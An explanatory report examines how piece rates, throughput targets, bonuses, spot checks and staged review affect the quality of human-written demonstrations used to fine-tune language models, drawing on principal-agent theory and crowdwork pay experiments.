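# How pay, time limits and review affect the quality of written demonstrations for language-model fine-tuning

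## How written demonstrations are bought, paid for and checked

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers first train it on an enormous amount of ordinary writing, which gives it fluent language and much knowledge but doesn't make it reliably do what a user asks. To make it do so more reliably, they train it further on *demonstrations*, each of which pairs a prompt (a question or instruction that a user might type) with an answer that a person wrote for the model to imitate. This further training, called *supervised fine-tuning*, makes the model more likely to produce similar answers.

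The people who write the answers are paid, usually as contractors. Someone else sets their rate per answer or per hour, the number of answers they write per day, and the number of people who check each answer. These terms could plausibly affect what they write. A writer with twenty minutes for an answer that needs an hour of research has to leave something out, and the model then learns to imitate whatever the reviewers accept.

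The best-known early case is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built before ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on their demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts. Contractors also ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and a second model learned to predict these rankings. The researchers then trained the first model to produce answers that the second scored highly. Developers have since added training against automatic checks. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) says that fine-tuning teaches form, preference rankings teach taste, and training against a program such as a software test teaches judgement. Models now generate some of the data that people used to write.

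### What the training does with a mistake

A model assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer y, each given the prompt x and the tokens before it, yields the probability of the whole answer, p(y|x). Fine-tuning adjusts the model to make the following quantity, the *loss*, as small as possible over N demonstrations:

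L = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The term −log p is zero when the model gives the writer's token a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Lowering the loss therefore means raising the probability of the tokens the writers typed.

The formula does not measure truth or usefulness. If a writer gives the wrong year for a treaty, training raises the probability of that year just as it would for the right one. An error the model would not have made by itself even counts for more at first than a correct phrase the model already expected, because the error's probability starts lower. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) objects to the loss because it treats an invented fact and an odd choice of synonym as the same sort of error, and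 because it pushes the model towards poor demonstrations as well as good ones.

Their own results fit the complaint. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using summaries written by the posters. Evaluators gave the top score to 23% of the posters' summaries, 20% of those from a large model trained only to imitate them, and 45% of those from a model of the same size trained further on human preferences. The posters were not paid writers, so the figures don't show how well contractors write, but the imitating model scored close to its examples. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) uses this tendency deliberately. It fine-tuned a model on people's actual responses, imperfections included, so that the model could stand in for inventory managers with ordinary human limitations.

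How much an error matters probably depends on how often it recurs. Training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so if one in ten answers to some type of question contains the same false claim, a perfectly fitted model produces that claim about one time in ten. Developers often set a model to favour its likelier continuations, which suppresses rare errors and reinforces common ones. A thousand unrelated errors may therefore do less harm than one error that hundreds of writers repeat.

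Ordinary fine-tuning also does not account for who supplied each example. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) estimates each worker's reliability during training and gives unreliable workers less weight. On question-answering data with simulated errors, this method beat ordinary fine-tuning in 152 of 162 configurations, by 5 percentage points on average. So the errors had reduced accuracy, and a better method could recover part of the loss. However, the workers in these tests chose from a fixed list of labels, and the method does not apply as it stands to long written answers.

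### From prompt to training set

Developers disclose little about how they obtain demonstrations. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documentation of six model families and found limited detail on how developers select and train annotators and filter the data. The process described below is therefore a composite of plausible arrangements, illustrated with an invented demonstration.

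A baker in Ohio asks whether to lease a delivery van at $450 a month for four years or buy one for $28,000 and sell it afterwards for about $12,000. She wants a recommendation and a table of each option's total cost.

A developer can order a thousand written answers from a *vendor*, a company that recruits and manages writers and reviewers and sells their work to model developers. The developer pays the vendor for each accepted item or each hour worked, and the vendor passes part of the money on to the writers and reviewers. The investor-research firm Sacra estimates that contractors at Mercor, a large San Francisco vendor, receive 60–70% of its gross revenue.

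The vendor assigns the baker's question to a *writer*, in this case an accountant, who earns an hourly rate or a fee per answer. The writer can usually decline a prompt that makes no sense but has no say in what happens to the answer after submitting it.

A first *reviewer*, often an experienced writer from the same pool, checks the answer against the project's instructions and can correct it, return it for another attempt or reject it. If the writer is paid per accepted answer, a rejection can mean no pay for the work. Reviewers are also paid by the hour or by the item, and those paid by the item have the same reason to hurry as the writer. A senior reviewer, who has formal credentials or a long record on the project, then reads the answers the first reviewer passed and can overrule those decisions. Senior reviewers normally earn a higher hourly rate. Mercor's *How To Earn Money Training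 AI Models Remotely* (2026) places review by licensed professionals in the highest-paying tier, although it describes reviewing AI output, not other people's writing.

A sequence like this, in which different people can each correct, return or reject an item, is called *staged review*. Afterwards, the vendor's quality staff, who are salaried or paid hourly, check a sample from the finished batch. If too many items fail, they can send the whole batch back. The developer receives the batches that pass and may run an *audit*, a check of data that the vendor's review has already passed. The audit is done by the developer's researchers or by an outside firm paid a fee. Depending on the contract, the developer can demand replacements or refuse to pay. Chalkidis lists a last, optional step in which the developer filters the data by rule or by hand, for instance to remove overlong answers. If the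 baker's answer has not been removed by then, it enters the training set.

The vendor is paid when the developer accepts the batch. The developer is therefore the first party in this process whose income doesn't depend on the answer passing, but it sees the answer last, after several people have already missed any remaining defect.

### Terms of payment and checking

A *piece rate* is a fixed payment for each completed or accepted item, regardless of how long it took. At $60 per answer, an accountant who spends ninety minutes on an answer earns $40 an hour, and one who spends forty minutes earns $90 an hour. *Hourly pay* removes this reward for speed, but also removes the direct reward for finishing an answer. *Performance-based payment* adds a bonus or deduction based on the measured quality of the work, such as an extra $15 for an answer that the reviewer scores at least four out of five.

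A *throughput target* is a required number of items per hour or day, or a maximum average time per item. It can turn hourly pay into something close to a piece rate. Suppose a vendor pays $45 an hour, but only for the first eighty minutes spent on each answer. Any writer who takes longer than that receives a flat $60 per answer, so only those who finish within the limit are paid for all their time.

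A *spot check* is a review of a sample of items instead of all of them. Reading 50 answers out of 1,000 costs a twentieth as much as reading every one, but leaves 950 unread. A *golden question* is an item with a known good answer that the vendor mixes in with ordinary items to test the worker. Both methods can detect and discourage carelessness if workers do not know which items will count.

Whether any of this improves the work depends on the task. An *effort-responsive task* is one that the same worker does better by trying harder or taking longer, such as looking up a tax rule. Workers who don't know how to read a balance sheet usually can't learn during one assignment, so for tasks that require that skill, a bonus can only help by attracting different people.

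### Mistakes and shortcuts

Defects in demonstrations are either mistakes or shortcuts. A *mistake* is a flaw that can appear in an answer even when the writer follows the instructions in good faith. A *shortcut* is a way of getting a demonstration accepted with less work than the instructions require.

| Class | Defect | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistake | Wrong fact | The answer states that a US business cannot deduct lease payments on a van from its taxable income. It generally can. |
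| Mistake | Faulty reasoning | The writer recommends the lease because $21,600 is less than $28,000, and forgets that the $12,000 sale brings the cost of buying down to $16,000. |
| Mistake | Missed instruction | Both totals are right, but they stand in a paragraph and there is no table. |
| Shortcut | Skipped research | The writer guesses the yearly insurance premium instead of looking it up. |
| Shortcut | Template | The opening, headings and closing advice match the writer's last thirty answers, with "van" in place of "oven". |
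| Shortcut | Minimum length | The project demands 300 words, and the last 120 repeat the recommendation. |
| Shortcut | Pasted AI text | The writer gives the prompt to a chatbot, changes a few words and submits the result. |

The two classes can look the same to a reviewer. The false sentence about tax may come from a writer who misunderstood the rule or from one who never looked it up. Training might help the first writer, and more frequent checks might help the second. Some shortcuts also produce good answers. Pasted AI text can be accurate and well organised, but the developer has then paid an accountant for something it could have generated at almost no cost, and it also gets the other model's tendencies and errors.

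### The work in late 2026

The typical assignment has grown longer and more specialised since InstructGPT. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, describes a Mercor project whose workers wrote a prompt, the ideal answer and then a detailed checklist of what made it ideal. Each task took hours and then went to further reviewers. Mercor's chief executive gives a similar account in *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, on Conversations with Tyler. In his example, a poet might write both a grading rubric and a response that would satisfy it.

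Developers also use the checklists to score a model's later attempts. A computer can test whether code runs, but Dzieza points out that there is no objective test of whether a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy is good. Developers therefore pay professionals to write the criteria. For the baker, the criteria might be that the answer recommends one option, subtracts the resale value and includes a table. This method checks only the qualities that somebody thought to list, and an accountant who forgets the resale value in the answer will probably forget it in the criteria too.

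Mercor pays about 30,000 people by the hour, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that some work ten hours a week and others forty or more, on projects that last weeks or months.

The broadest current figures on pay come from AITraining.jobs, a job board that collects advertisements from many vendors. On December 5, 2026, its *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) put typical pay at $35 to $150 an hour, with a median of $50, based on 3,262 advertised rates on 49 platforms. These figures cover all kinds of AI training work, including rating and transcription, not only writing demonstrations. The site's *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) gives a median of $60 for coding roles and discloses that the site may earn commissions on referrals.

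Specialists can see much higher offers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, gives rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed-matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. Rates also vary widely by platform. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists a median of $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. That gap may partly reflect differences in the difficulty of the jobs and the credentials they require. All of these figures are advertised rates, not earnings, and they don't show whether workers must also meet a throughput target.

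### Why quality is hard to pay for

Quality is fairly simple to measure when a task has fixed answers. One dataset that Ghiasvand and colleagues used contains the judgements of 4,048 crowd workers on whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. Each worker was scored on agreement with a reference label, and the scores ranged from 9% to 100%. A vendor could base pay on this score. If there is no reference label, the vendor can ask several workers the same question and use the majority answer.

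Neither method works well in the baker's case. Two good accountants could recommend different options, because one gives more weight to the risk of repairs and the other to the total cost, and a vendor cannot take a majority vote over two essays. Someone has to judge them, and judges differ. When Stiennon and colleagues compared pairs of summaries, each shorter than 48 tokens, the researchers agreed on which was better 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Some of those pairs must have been close in quality, and readers should agree more often about a plain factual error than about a matter of taste. Still, when a bonus depends on one reader's preference, whether a writer earns it is partly luck.

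Careful review is also expensive. Suppose the accountant spends ninety minutes on an answer at $100 an hour, which costs $150. A reviewer at $120 an hour might need forty-five minutes to look up each claim and redo the sums, which adds $90. Just reading the answer through would take the reviewer five minutes and add $10. A reviewer who does only that will notice a missing table, but may well miss the false sentence about tax and can't tell a researched insurance premium from a plausible guess. If pay depends on this quick review, a writer who looks up the premium earns no more than one who guesses.

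## What economic models predict about piece rates, bonuses and spot checks

A developer that buys a demonstration sees the answer but not how much effort went into it. Economists call this a *principal-agent problem*. The principal is the developer, or the vendor on its behalf, and the agent is the writer, who decides how hard to work. *Sequential Contract Design for Budgeted Crowdsourcing* (2026) uses the usual setup for online work, in which the principal commits to a payment for each possible outcome and the agent then chooses the effort that maximises expected payment minus the cost of that effort.

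The principal can therefore influence the writer's effort only through the payment rule. The rule has to leave the writer better off than turning the job down, and it has to make the effort the principal wants the writer's best choice. If the developer could watch the accountant look up the baker's insurance premium, it could pay for that research directly. Since it can't, it has to pay for something it can observe, such as the number of answers or a reviewer's score, which depends only partly on the research.

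These models predict the direction in which a payment rule changes workers' behavior and the conditions under which a spot check works. Measuring how strongly real workers respond requires experiments on pay.

### Paying for quantity when accuracy is hard to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect creative thinking and writing. Piece rates in a factory may similarly lead workers to produce more at the expense of quality. When people write demonstrations, an employer can easily count their answers but has more difficulty measuring accuracy.

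In the model, the worker receives a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of measured output. If nothing else mattered, the best rate would be

α = B / (1 + r c σ²)

B is the value of one more unit to the principal, r is how strongly the worker dislikes risk, σ² is the noise in the measurement, and c is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome. If the measurement is perfect or the worker doesn't mind risk, the best rate is B, the full value of each extra unit.

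An unmeasured activity changes this. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, the formula becomes

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of one more answer, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of care. C₁₂ is how much an extra answer raises the cost of one more unit of care, and C₂₂ is how much each added unit of care raises the cost of the next. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of care that each extra answer displaces. Suppose an extra answer is worth $10 to the developer, a unit of care is worth $15, and each extra answer displaces half a unit of care. Each extra answer then costs the developer $7.50 in lost care, so the best piece rate is $2.50, with the rest of the writer's pay as a fixed sum. If the displaced care is worth more than $10, the formula gives a negative rate. If instead writing many answers about small businesses taught the accountant the tax rules, and so made care easier,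 the best piece rate would exceed $10.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also identify conditions under which the best rate is exactly zero, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. Their case is a home-remodelling contractor. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. The result depends on three assumptions:

- The unmeasured part is essential, so the job is worthless without it.
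- The worker can shift effort freely between the parts, and only the total is tiring.
- The worker will do a certain amount of work without any incentive, and is willing to divide it as the employer asks.

In this case, any reward for speed leads the worker to put all their effort into speed, which makes the work worthless. Under a fixed wage, the worker puts moderate effort into both speed and quality.

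The model's first two assumptions seem roughly right for the accountant, since a fast answer with invented figures has little value and the same hour can go into research or into another answer. The assumption that the accountant will work without an incentive is more doubtful. It might hold for an employee who takes pride in the job, but fail for an anonymous contractor who expects to leave the project next week. Such a contractor would do very little work for flat pay. Hourly pay also differs somewhat from the model's fixed wage because it rewards recorded time, so a writer can earn more by working slowly.

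Holmstrom and Milgrom use a related argument to explain why a magazine might pay a freelancer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage. Independent contractors own the lasting value their work creates, so they have a reason to protect it even when they are paid by volume. A freelancer's reputation with editors could be an asset of this kind. But demonstrations have no byline, and their writers may have no reputation at stake beyond a score in the vendor's system. The argument therefore supports piece rates less strongly for demonstrations than for magazine writing.

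The same theory suggests two remedies besides changing the rate. An employer who can't measure performance well can restrict what workers do on paid time, or split the job so that one person does the parts that are easy to measure and another does the rest on flatter pay. A vendor might pay a researcher by the hour to find the van's insurance and repair costs, then pay a writer by the item to turn those figures into an answer.

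### When a spot check deters hurried work

A piece rate doesn't have to ruin accuracy if someone checks the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that manufacturers who pay piece rates often monitor quality carefully. A vendor can work out how much checking it would need with a small calculation.

Suppose a project pays $10 for each accepted item. A careful writer takes 30 minutes per item and earns $20 an hour. A hurried writer takes 12 minutes and earns $50 an hour if every item passes. Careful work would earn $4 in those 12 minutes, so a hurried item earns $6 more. To remove the financial incentive to hurry, checking must reduce the pay for a hurried item by at least $6 on average.

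Let q be the probability that a reviewer checks a hurried item and d the probability that the reviewer then notices the defect. A writer who gets caught loses the $10 and also future work worth F. Careful work pays at least as well only if

q × d × (10 + F) ≥ 6

If reviewers check 5% of items and notice 80% of the defects in those items, q × d is 0.04. The total loss must then be at least $150, so F must be at least $140.

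This is less demanding than it may look if the writer values the job, but very demanding if not. F is only the part of the writer's future income from the project that other work wouldn't replace. If the accountant could earn $15 an hour elsewhere, the project pays an extra $5 an hour, which adds up to $140 over 28 hours. A writer who expects the project to end tomorrow has an F of about zero. To deter that writer, reviewers who notice 80% of defects would have to check 75% of the items. If they notice only half, even checking everything isn't enough.

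Raising the piece rate makes hurrying more profitable, but it also makes the job more worth keeping. At $20 per item, a hurried item brings in $12 more than its time is worth, and F must be at least $280. At that rate, a careful writer earns $40 an hour, $25 more than the alternative, so losing about 11 hours of future work would cost the writer $280. Higher pay can therefore improve care, provided that the vendor removes writers it catches.

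The detection probability d is probably the least reliable number in the example, because it differs so much between defects. If d is 80% for a missing table and 10% for a guessed insurance premium, the required F is $140 for the table and $1,190 for the premium. The same spot check can therefore make writers format an answer properly but do little to make them research it. False alarms weaken the deterrent further, because careful writers also risk the penalty and so gain less by being careful.

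### What a sample can show

Spot checks also tell the buyer something about the rest of the batch. If a share p of the items is defective, each sampled item is sound with probability 1 − p, and all n are sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one defect is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A random sample of 50 items has a 99.5% chance of containing at least one defective item when 10% of all items are defective, a 64% chance when 2% are, and a 39% chance when 1% are. It will almost certainly expose a bad batch but will often miss a moderate problem.

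A batch whose sample is clean may also contain more defects than people tend to assume. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that a run of operations without a complication doesn't mean the risk is zero. After n cases with no event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n, as long as n is above 30. The rule follows from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 5% and solving for p. If 50 demonstrations sampled from 1,000 are all clean, the upper limit for the defect rate is about 6%, or some 60 defective items. Lowering the limit to 1% takes a clean sample of about 300.

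Both formulas assume that the reviewer notices every defect. If the reviewer notices only a share d of them, the limit becomes roughly 3/(n × d). With 50 apparently clean items and a reviewer who notices half the defects, the limit is 12%.

Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) write in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* that annotation projects often check too small a sample, with no statistical reason for its size. They recommend *acceptance sampling*, a method from manufacturing in which the buyer accepts or rejects a whole batch based on the number of defects in a sample. The buyer doesn't learn the exact error rate, but needs up to 50% fewer inspections for similar statistical guarantees.

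Suppose a developer reads 50 demonstrations from a batch of 1,000 and accepts the batch if it finds no more than one defect. It would accept a batch with 10% defects only about 3% of the time and a batch with 2% defects about 74% of the time, so a vendor with fairly good work would still have about one batch in four rejected. A larger sample reduces both kinds of error but costs more to review.

The method of Klie and colleagues assumes that errors are independent, but errors in demonstrations often won't be, because a writer may repeat the same shortcut in every answer. If 100 writers supply ten items each and the developer reads 50 items at random, there is about a 60% chance that the developer reads nothing by a given writer. Checking some items from every writer would better detect the few who paste AI text, but it makes the error rate of the whole batch harder to calculate when writers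 supply different numbers of items.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

In theory, staged review can remove most defects, but how many remain depends on how often the second reviewer catches what the first missed. Suppose 20% of items are defective, each of two reviewers would catch 70% of the defects if working alone, and the reviewers correct everything they catch. If their misses are statistically independent, the defective share falls to 20% × 0.3 × 0.3 = 1.8%. If the second reviewer catches only 20% of what the first missed, it falls to 20% × 0.3 × 0.8 = 4.8%.

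The second reviewer's catch rate can be lower without any drop in effort, because the first reviewer leaves mostly hard defects. Suppose two thirds of the defects are easy to see, like a missing table, and any reviewer catches 95% of them. The other third are hard to see, like the guessed premium, and any reviewer catches 20%. Each reviewer working alone would catch 70% of all defects, but the second catches only 28% of those the first missed. About 4.3% of the items remain defective, even though neither reviewer influenced the other. A third, equally able reviewer would reduce that only to about 3.4%, whereas the calculation that assumes full independence gives 0.5%. For the hard defects, giving one reviewer the time or the sources to check the premium would help more than adding another reviewer.

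Reviewers can also rely too much on each other. A senior reviewer who knows that a colleague has passed an answer may trust that decision, and the colleague may expect the senior reviewer to find any serious errors. Either belief further lowers the share of errors caught.

### Paying reviewers by the item

Reviewers are also agents whose effort is hidden, and they have a stronger incentive than writers to cut corners. The accountant's reviewer, for example, needs 45 minutes for a full check but only five for a read-through. If the vendor pays $90 per review, the reviewer earns $120 an hour doing full checks and $1,080 an hour doing read-throughs. Approving without reading is even faster. Returning an item may mean writing an explanation, answering the writer's objections and reading a second version, perhaps for no extra pay. In that case, a piece rate encourages reviewers to approve items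 as well as to work quickly.

The threat of a later audit does less to correct this than it does for writers, because a reviewer who skips the reading gets into trouble only if the item happened to be defective. Suppose a careful check costs the reviewer $6 in additional time and catches 70% of defects, and an auditor later rereads 10% of the approved items and recognises every defect. When 20% of the items are defective, checking carefully is worthwhile only if the penalty for a missed defect is at least $429:

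0.20 × 0.70 × 0.10 × 429 ≈ 6

After a first reviewer has reduced the share of defective demonstrations to 6%, the second reviewer's penalty has to be at least $1,429. If the remaining defects are hard and the second reviewer can catch only a fifth of them, the minimum rises to $5,000. Each successful stage of review therefore makes the next reviewer harder to motivate.

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes the same difficulty in supervising AI. As a system's errors become rarer, it costs more to keep people checking for them. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, a worker receives an AI's output, which is wrong with probability p, and chooses how hard to look for an error. This effort affects the accuracy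 of the result only when the output is wrong. If the worker earns a fixed reward for each correct result, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, so it rises at least tenfold when the error rate falls from 10% to 1%.

Yin and colleagues show that under any rule based only on observed accuracy, however complicated, the payment still grows without limit as p approaches zero, though it may grow as slowly as the logarithm of 1/p. Their result covers ordinary golden questions, random spot checks and payment for agreement with other workers. It concerns workers who correct AI output, but the reasoning also applies to reviewers of human drafts because it depends only on how rare the errors are.

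Their solution is to plant errors deliberately. The principal replaces a small share ρ of the AI's outputs with ones it knows to be wrong, and pays a bonus for each one the worker corrects. The reward for checking then depends on ρ instead of the natural error rate. In the example above, a vendor that planted defects in 5% of the queue would have to offer about $171 for each one caught. It would then expect to pay 0.05 × 0.70 × $171, or about $6 per item, which is what careful reading costs the reviewer.

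Reviewers must not be able to recognise the planted items without checking them. Yin and colleagues suggest using real mistakes that were corrected earlier, since these look like natural errors. A vendor would also have to require reviewers to identify the defect, because otherwise they could earn every bonus by rejecting everything. The numerical tests by Yin and colleagues assume that workers respond exactly as the model predicts, so it is still unknown whether real reviewers would.

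### A bonus for the average quality of written answers

The calculations so far treat an item as either sound or defective, but a vendor can also score answers on a scale and base pay on the average score. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses this arrangement, with written answers for supervised fine-tuning as one of its cases.

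In the model, the quality of each answer is a draw from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance σ². The mean θ is the writer's level of effort, or commitment. A writer who tries harder produces better answers on average, but any single answer can still be better or worse than usual. The company can't see θ, so it examines n answers and calculates the *maximum-likelihood estimate*, which is the value of θ that makes the observed scores most probable. For a normal distribution, this is the average of the scores.

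The contract pays every writer a base amount W₀ and adds a bonus W_b for writers whose estimate reaches a threshold τ. The company announces this rule before the writer chooses θ. The model assumes that writers dislike risk, that each additional unit of effort is at least as burdensome as the last, and that payments have upper and lower limits.

A slightly higher θ improves the writer's chance of the bonus. With σ set to 1, the gain in expected bonus per unit of effort is

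W_b × √(n/2π) × exp(−n(θ − τ)²/2)

The benefit of a little extra effort follows a bell curve centred on the threshold. When n is small, the average is noisy, so extra effort helps a little over a wide range. As n grows, the average becomes more precise, and extra effort helps greatly near the threshold but hardly at all far above it. The writer adds effort until the gain from a little more equals its cost. With larger n, that point moves down towards the threshold, and the margin above it shrinks roughly like √(log n / n).

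The random error of the average also shrinks, in proportion to 1/√n, so the writer's margin is only about √(log n) times the typical error. The chance of missing the bonus through bad luck then falls in proportion to 1/√(n log n). It would fall exponentially with n if the writer's effort stayed a fixed distance above the threshold, as in an ordinary hypothesis test, where the quantity being tested doesn't change in response to the test.

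The difference is large even for modest samples. The table uses the formulas above, with σ = 1 and a cost of effort that makes the constants cancel. Both writers start with the same effort at n = 25.

| Answers examined | Chance of missing the bonus, effort stays fixed | Chance of missing the bonus, writer adjusts effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 1.6% |
| 400 | less than one in a trillion | 0.7% |

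In the paper's main theorem, Θ(1/√(n log n)) is the variance of the pass-or-fail result under a contract that leads the writer to choose the effort the company would have specified if it could see effort. The Θ means that the variance shrinks at this rate, apart from constant factors. When failure is rare, this variance is almost equal to the chance of failing. It therefore measures how much luck remains in the writer's pay, not the share of bad answers.

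Luck matters to the company because people who dislike risk want higher average pay to accept it. The same rate therefore limits how far the company's payoff falls below what it could achieve if it could see effort. Liu, Cai and colleagues also construct a case that meets their assumptions where no contract of this form does better.

Paying in proportion to the average score, with no threshold, reduces the shortfall faster, at a rate of 1/n. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that no other type of contract can improve on that rate. In practice, though, a threshold gives the company clearer control over how much effort a writer chooses to make. These rates apply as n becomes large, which may never happen with long demonstrations. At ninety minutes each, the accountant finishes about 27 answers in a forty-hour week, and checking all of them closely would be too expensive.

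Liu, Wang and colleagues are similarly pessimistic about having experts check preference judgements. On three of the four datasets they examined, the expert would have to check about 100 to 500 judgements per worker to tell careful workers from less careful ones reasonably well. They point out that a company with enough experts for that could have the experts do the work instead, although it would then have to find out whether the experts were careful.

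The normal model also leaves out the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described, because it has only one kind of effort, which raises quality by definition. If the reviewer's score depends more on fluent prose and tidy headings than on whether the insurance premium is correct, a writer can raise their average score by polishing. Reviewing a larger sample would estimate that average more precisely but would not correct for the polishing.

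### Golden questions and the Prolific experiment

Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two criteria for golden questions from their assumptions. The answers should be highly certain, because a wrong-looking answer is weak evidence of low effort when thoughtful people disagree about the question. The questions should also have the same format as the ordinary ones. Otherwise workers can recognise them and make an effort only on those, so their performance there won't represent the rest of their work. They suggest using a few tens of questions, or up to a hundred, because workers can identify and exploit a small set more easily.

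In preference tasks, a worker chooses the better of two answers. To find candidates for these tasks, the researchers used a reward model, a program that predicts which answer people will prefer, and selected the pairs where its predictions were most confident. On most of six preference datasets, the predictions for the most confident tenth of pairs matched the recorded choice more than 90% of the time. The researchers suggest that human experts could then filter the selected pairs further.

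An experiment tested the criteria on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person chose the safer AI answer in each of nine pairs, two of which were golden questions. For 45 participants, the golden questions looked like the other seven. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction telling them which answer to select, like the attention checks in many surveys. Everyone received a base payment, and those who got both golden questions right received a bonus of half that amount.

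Among participants whose golden questions looked ordinary, those who answered both correctly were right on 92.2% of the seven remaining pairs, compared with 81.1% for those who missed at least one. With the explicit instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The gap was therefore larger with the ordinary-looking questions (11 percentage points, compared with 7), which is consistent with the format criterion.

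That is fairly weak evidence. On seven questions, 92.2% is about six and a half correct answers and 81.1% is just under six, and the difference between the two gaps is only 4 points in a sample of 90. The paper suggests that the ordinary-looking questions may also have encouraged more careful behaviour, but comparing those who passed with those who failed can't establish this, because more accurate people will do better on both sets of questions even if the bonus changes nobody's effort. The experiment also had no group without a bonus.

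The participants also chose between finished answers rather than writing their own. Golden questions are harder to use for writing, because somebody has to read and judge each answer. A vendor could plant a question about whether a business can deduct its lease payments and check that one fact with fairly little work. The two criteria then conflict, because the prompts with the most certain answers are often the easiest. A writer could pass all of them and still guess the baker's insurance premium.

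## Experiments on pay

Raising the pay for written answers can change who takes the job, how many answers they write, and how carefully they write each one. Suppose the vendor in the baker's case raises its fee from $60 to $90 per answer and the answers get better. The accountants already on the project may be looking up more insurance premiums, or better accountants may have joined. If the improvement came from better accountants joining, a bonus for the existing ones might not have improved the answers.

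Researchers can isolate the effect of pay on how carefully people work by recruiting people first and then assigning their pay at random, so that each group contains the same sorts of people. Giving everyone the same amount of work also removes differences in quantity. Many of these experiments took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where *requesters* post short tasks and workers choose among them. If a requester rejects a submission, the worker earns nothing for it and gets a lower approval rating.

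### Higher pay, more work, the same accuracy

The best-known result comes from Winter Mason and Duncan Watts's 2009 paper, *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*. In one of its two experiments, participants put shuffled traffic-camera pictures back in order. The camera took a picture every two seconds, so the order was hard to work out when traffic was slow, according to *The "Dark Matter" of Social Interaction*, The Penn Gazette's account of a talk by Watts. Each participant worked at one of three pay levels without knowing that there were others. Those on higher pay did more work but were no more accurate.

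The Penn Gazette describes the payment in Mason and Watts's study as a bonus for accuracy. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, describe it as a fixed reward for each completed task. Their account is probably more exact, since they designed their own experiments as a follow-up to the published paper. They also find the result unsurprising, because workers on a fixed reward earn most by doing each task just well enough and moving on. On this reading, the study showed that a higher piece rate leads workers to complete more items, but it leaves open whether paying for accuracy improves it.

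In a survey after the task, the payment workers considered fair was always higher than what they had received, and it rose with their pay. Mason and Watts concluded that workers treat the offered pay as an *anchor*, a first figure that influences later judgements. By this explanation, better-paid workers tried no harder because they thought their work was worth more and so felt no better rewarded than anyone else. The sorting experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the simpler one that workers weren't paid for accuracy.

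Mason and Watts's other experiment used word puzzles and varied the payment rule. Some workers earned money for each word they found, and others only for each puzzle they finished. Paying by the puzzle, which they call a quota, produced better work for less money. A fee for each accepted demonstration resembles this quota if reviewers insist on a complete answer, but it is closer to paying for each word found if they accept anything submitted.

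### When a bonus improves accuracy

*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) tested tying part of the pay to quality. In the first experiment, 1,000 workers proofread an article of 500 to 700 words into which the researchers had inserted 20 spelling errors. Everyone accepted the job for a base payment of $0.50 before learning of any bonus. One group got no bonus, another got an extra dollar regardless of what they found, and a third got the dollar only if they found 75% of the typos that other workers found.

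Workers with the quality bonus found 1.3 more typos on average than those with no bonus. The unconditional dollar had the same effect. Average pay with the quality bonus was $0.97 per worker, so each additional typo found cost about 36 cents, compared with 77 cents when everyone got the dollar.

An unconditional dollar made people more careful. Ho and colleagues suspected this was because workers never regard their pay as fully guaranteed, as a requester can reject bad work. To test this, they promised half the workers in each group the base payment for finding a single typo, and put the first typo near the top of the article. Among workers without a bonus, those given this promise found 1.5 fewer typos than those on ordinary terms. Removing the fear of rejection thus lowered accuracy about as much as the bonus had raised it. Workers may also have taken the promise as a sign that the requester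 didn't expect much.

Further experiments on the same task varied the threshold and the size of the bonus. A $1 bonus for finding 25% or 75% of the typos improved the work by about the same amount, although the result for 25% was less certain. Requiring 100% did not clearly improve the work, perhaps because some workers gave up. Workers asked to find 25% of the typos found 1.9 more than those asked to find at least 5, even though the targets were nearly the same for a text with 20 typos. Workers with the percentage target did not know the total and may have aimed high to be safe. This suggests that setting an exact minimum, such as 300 words, can lead workers to do no more than that.

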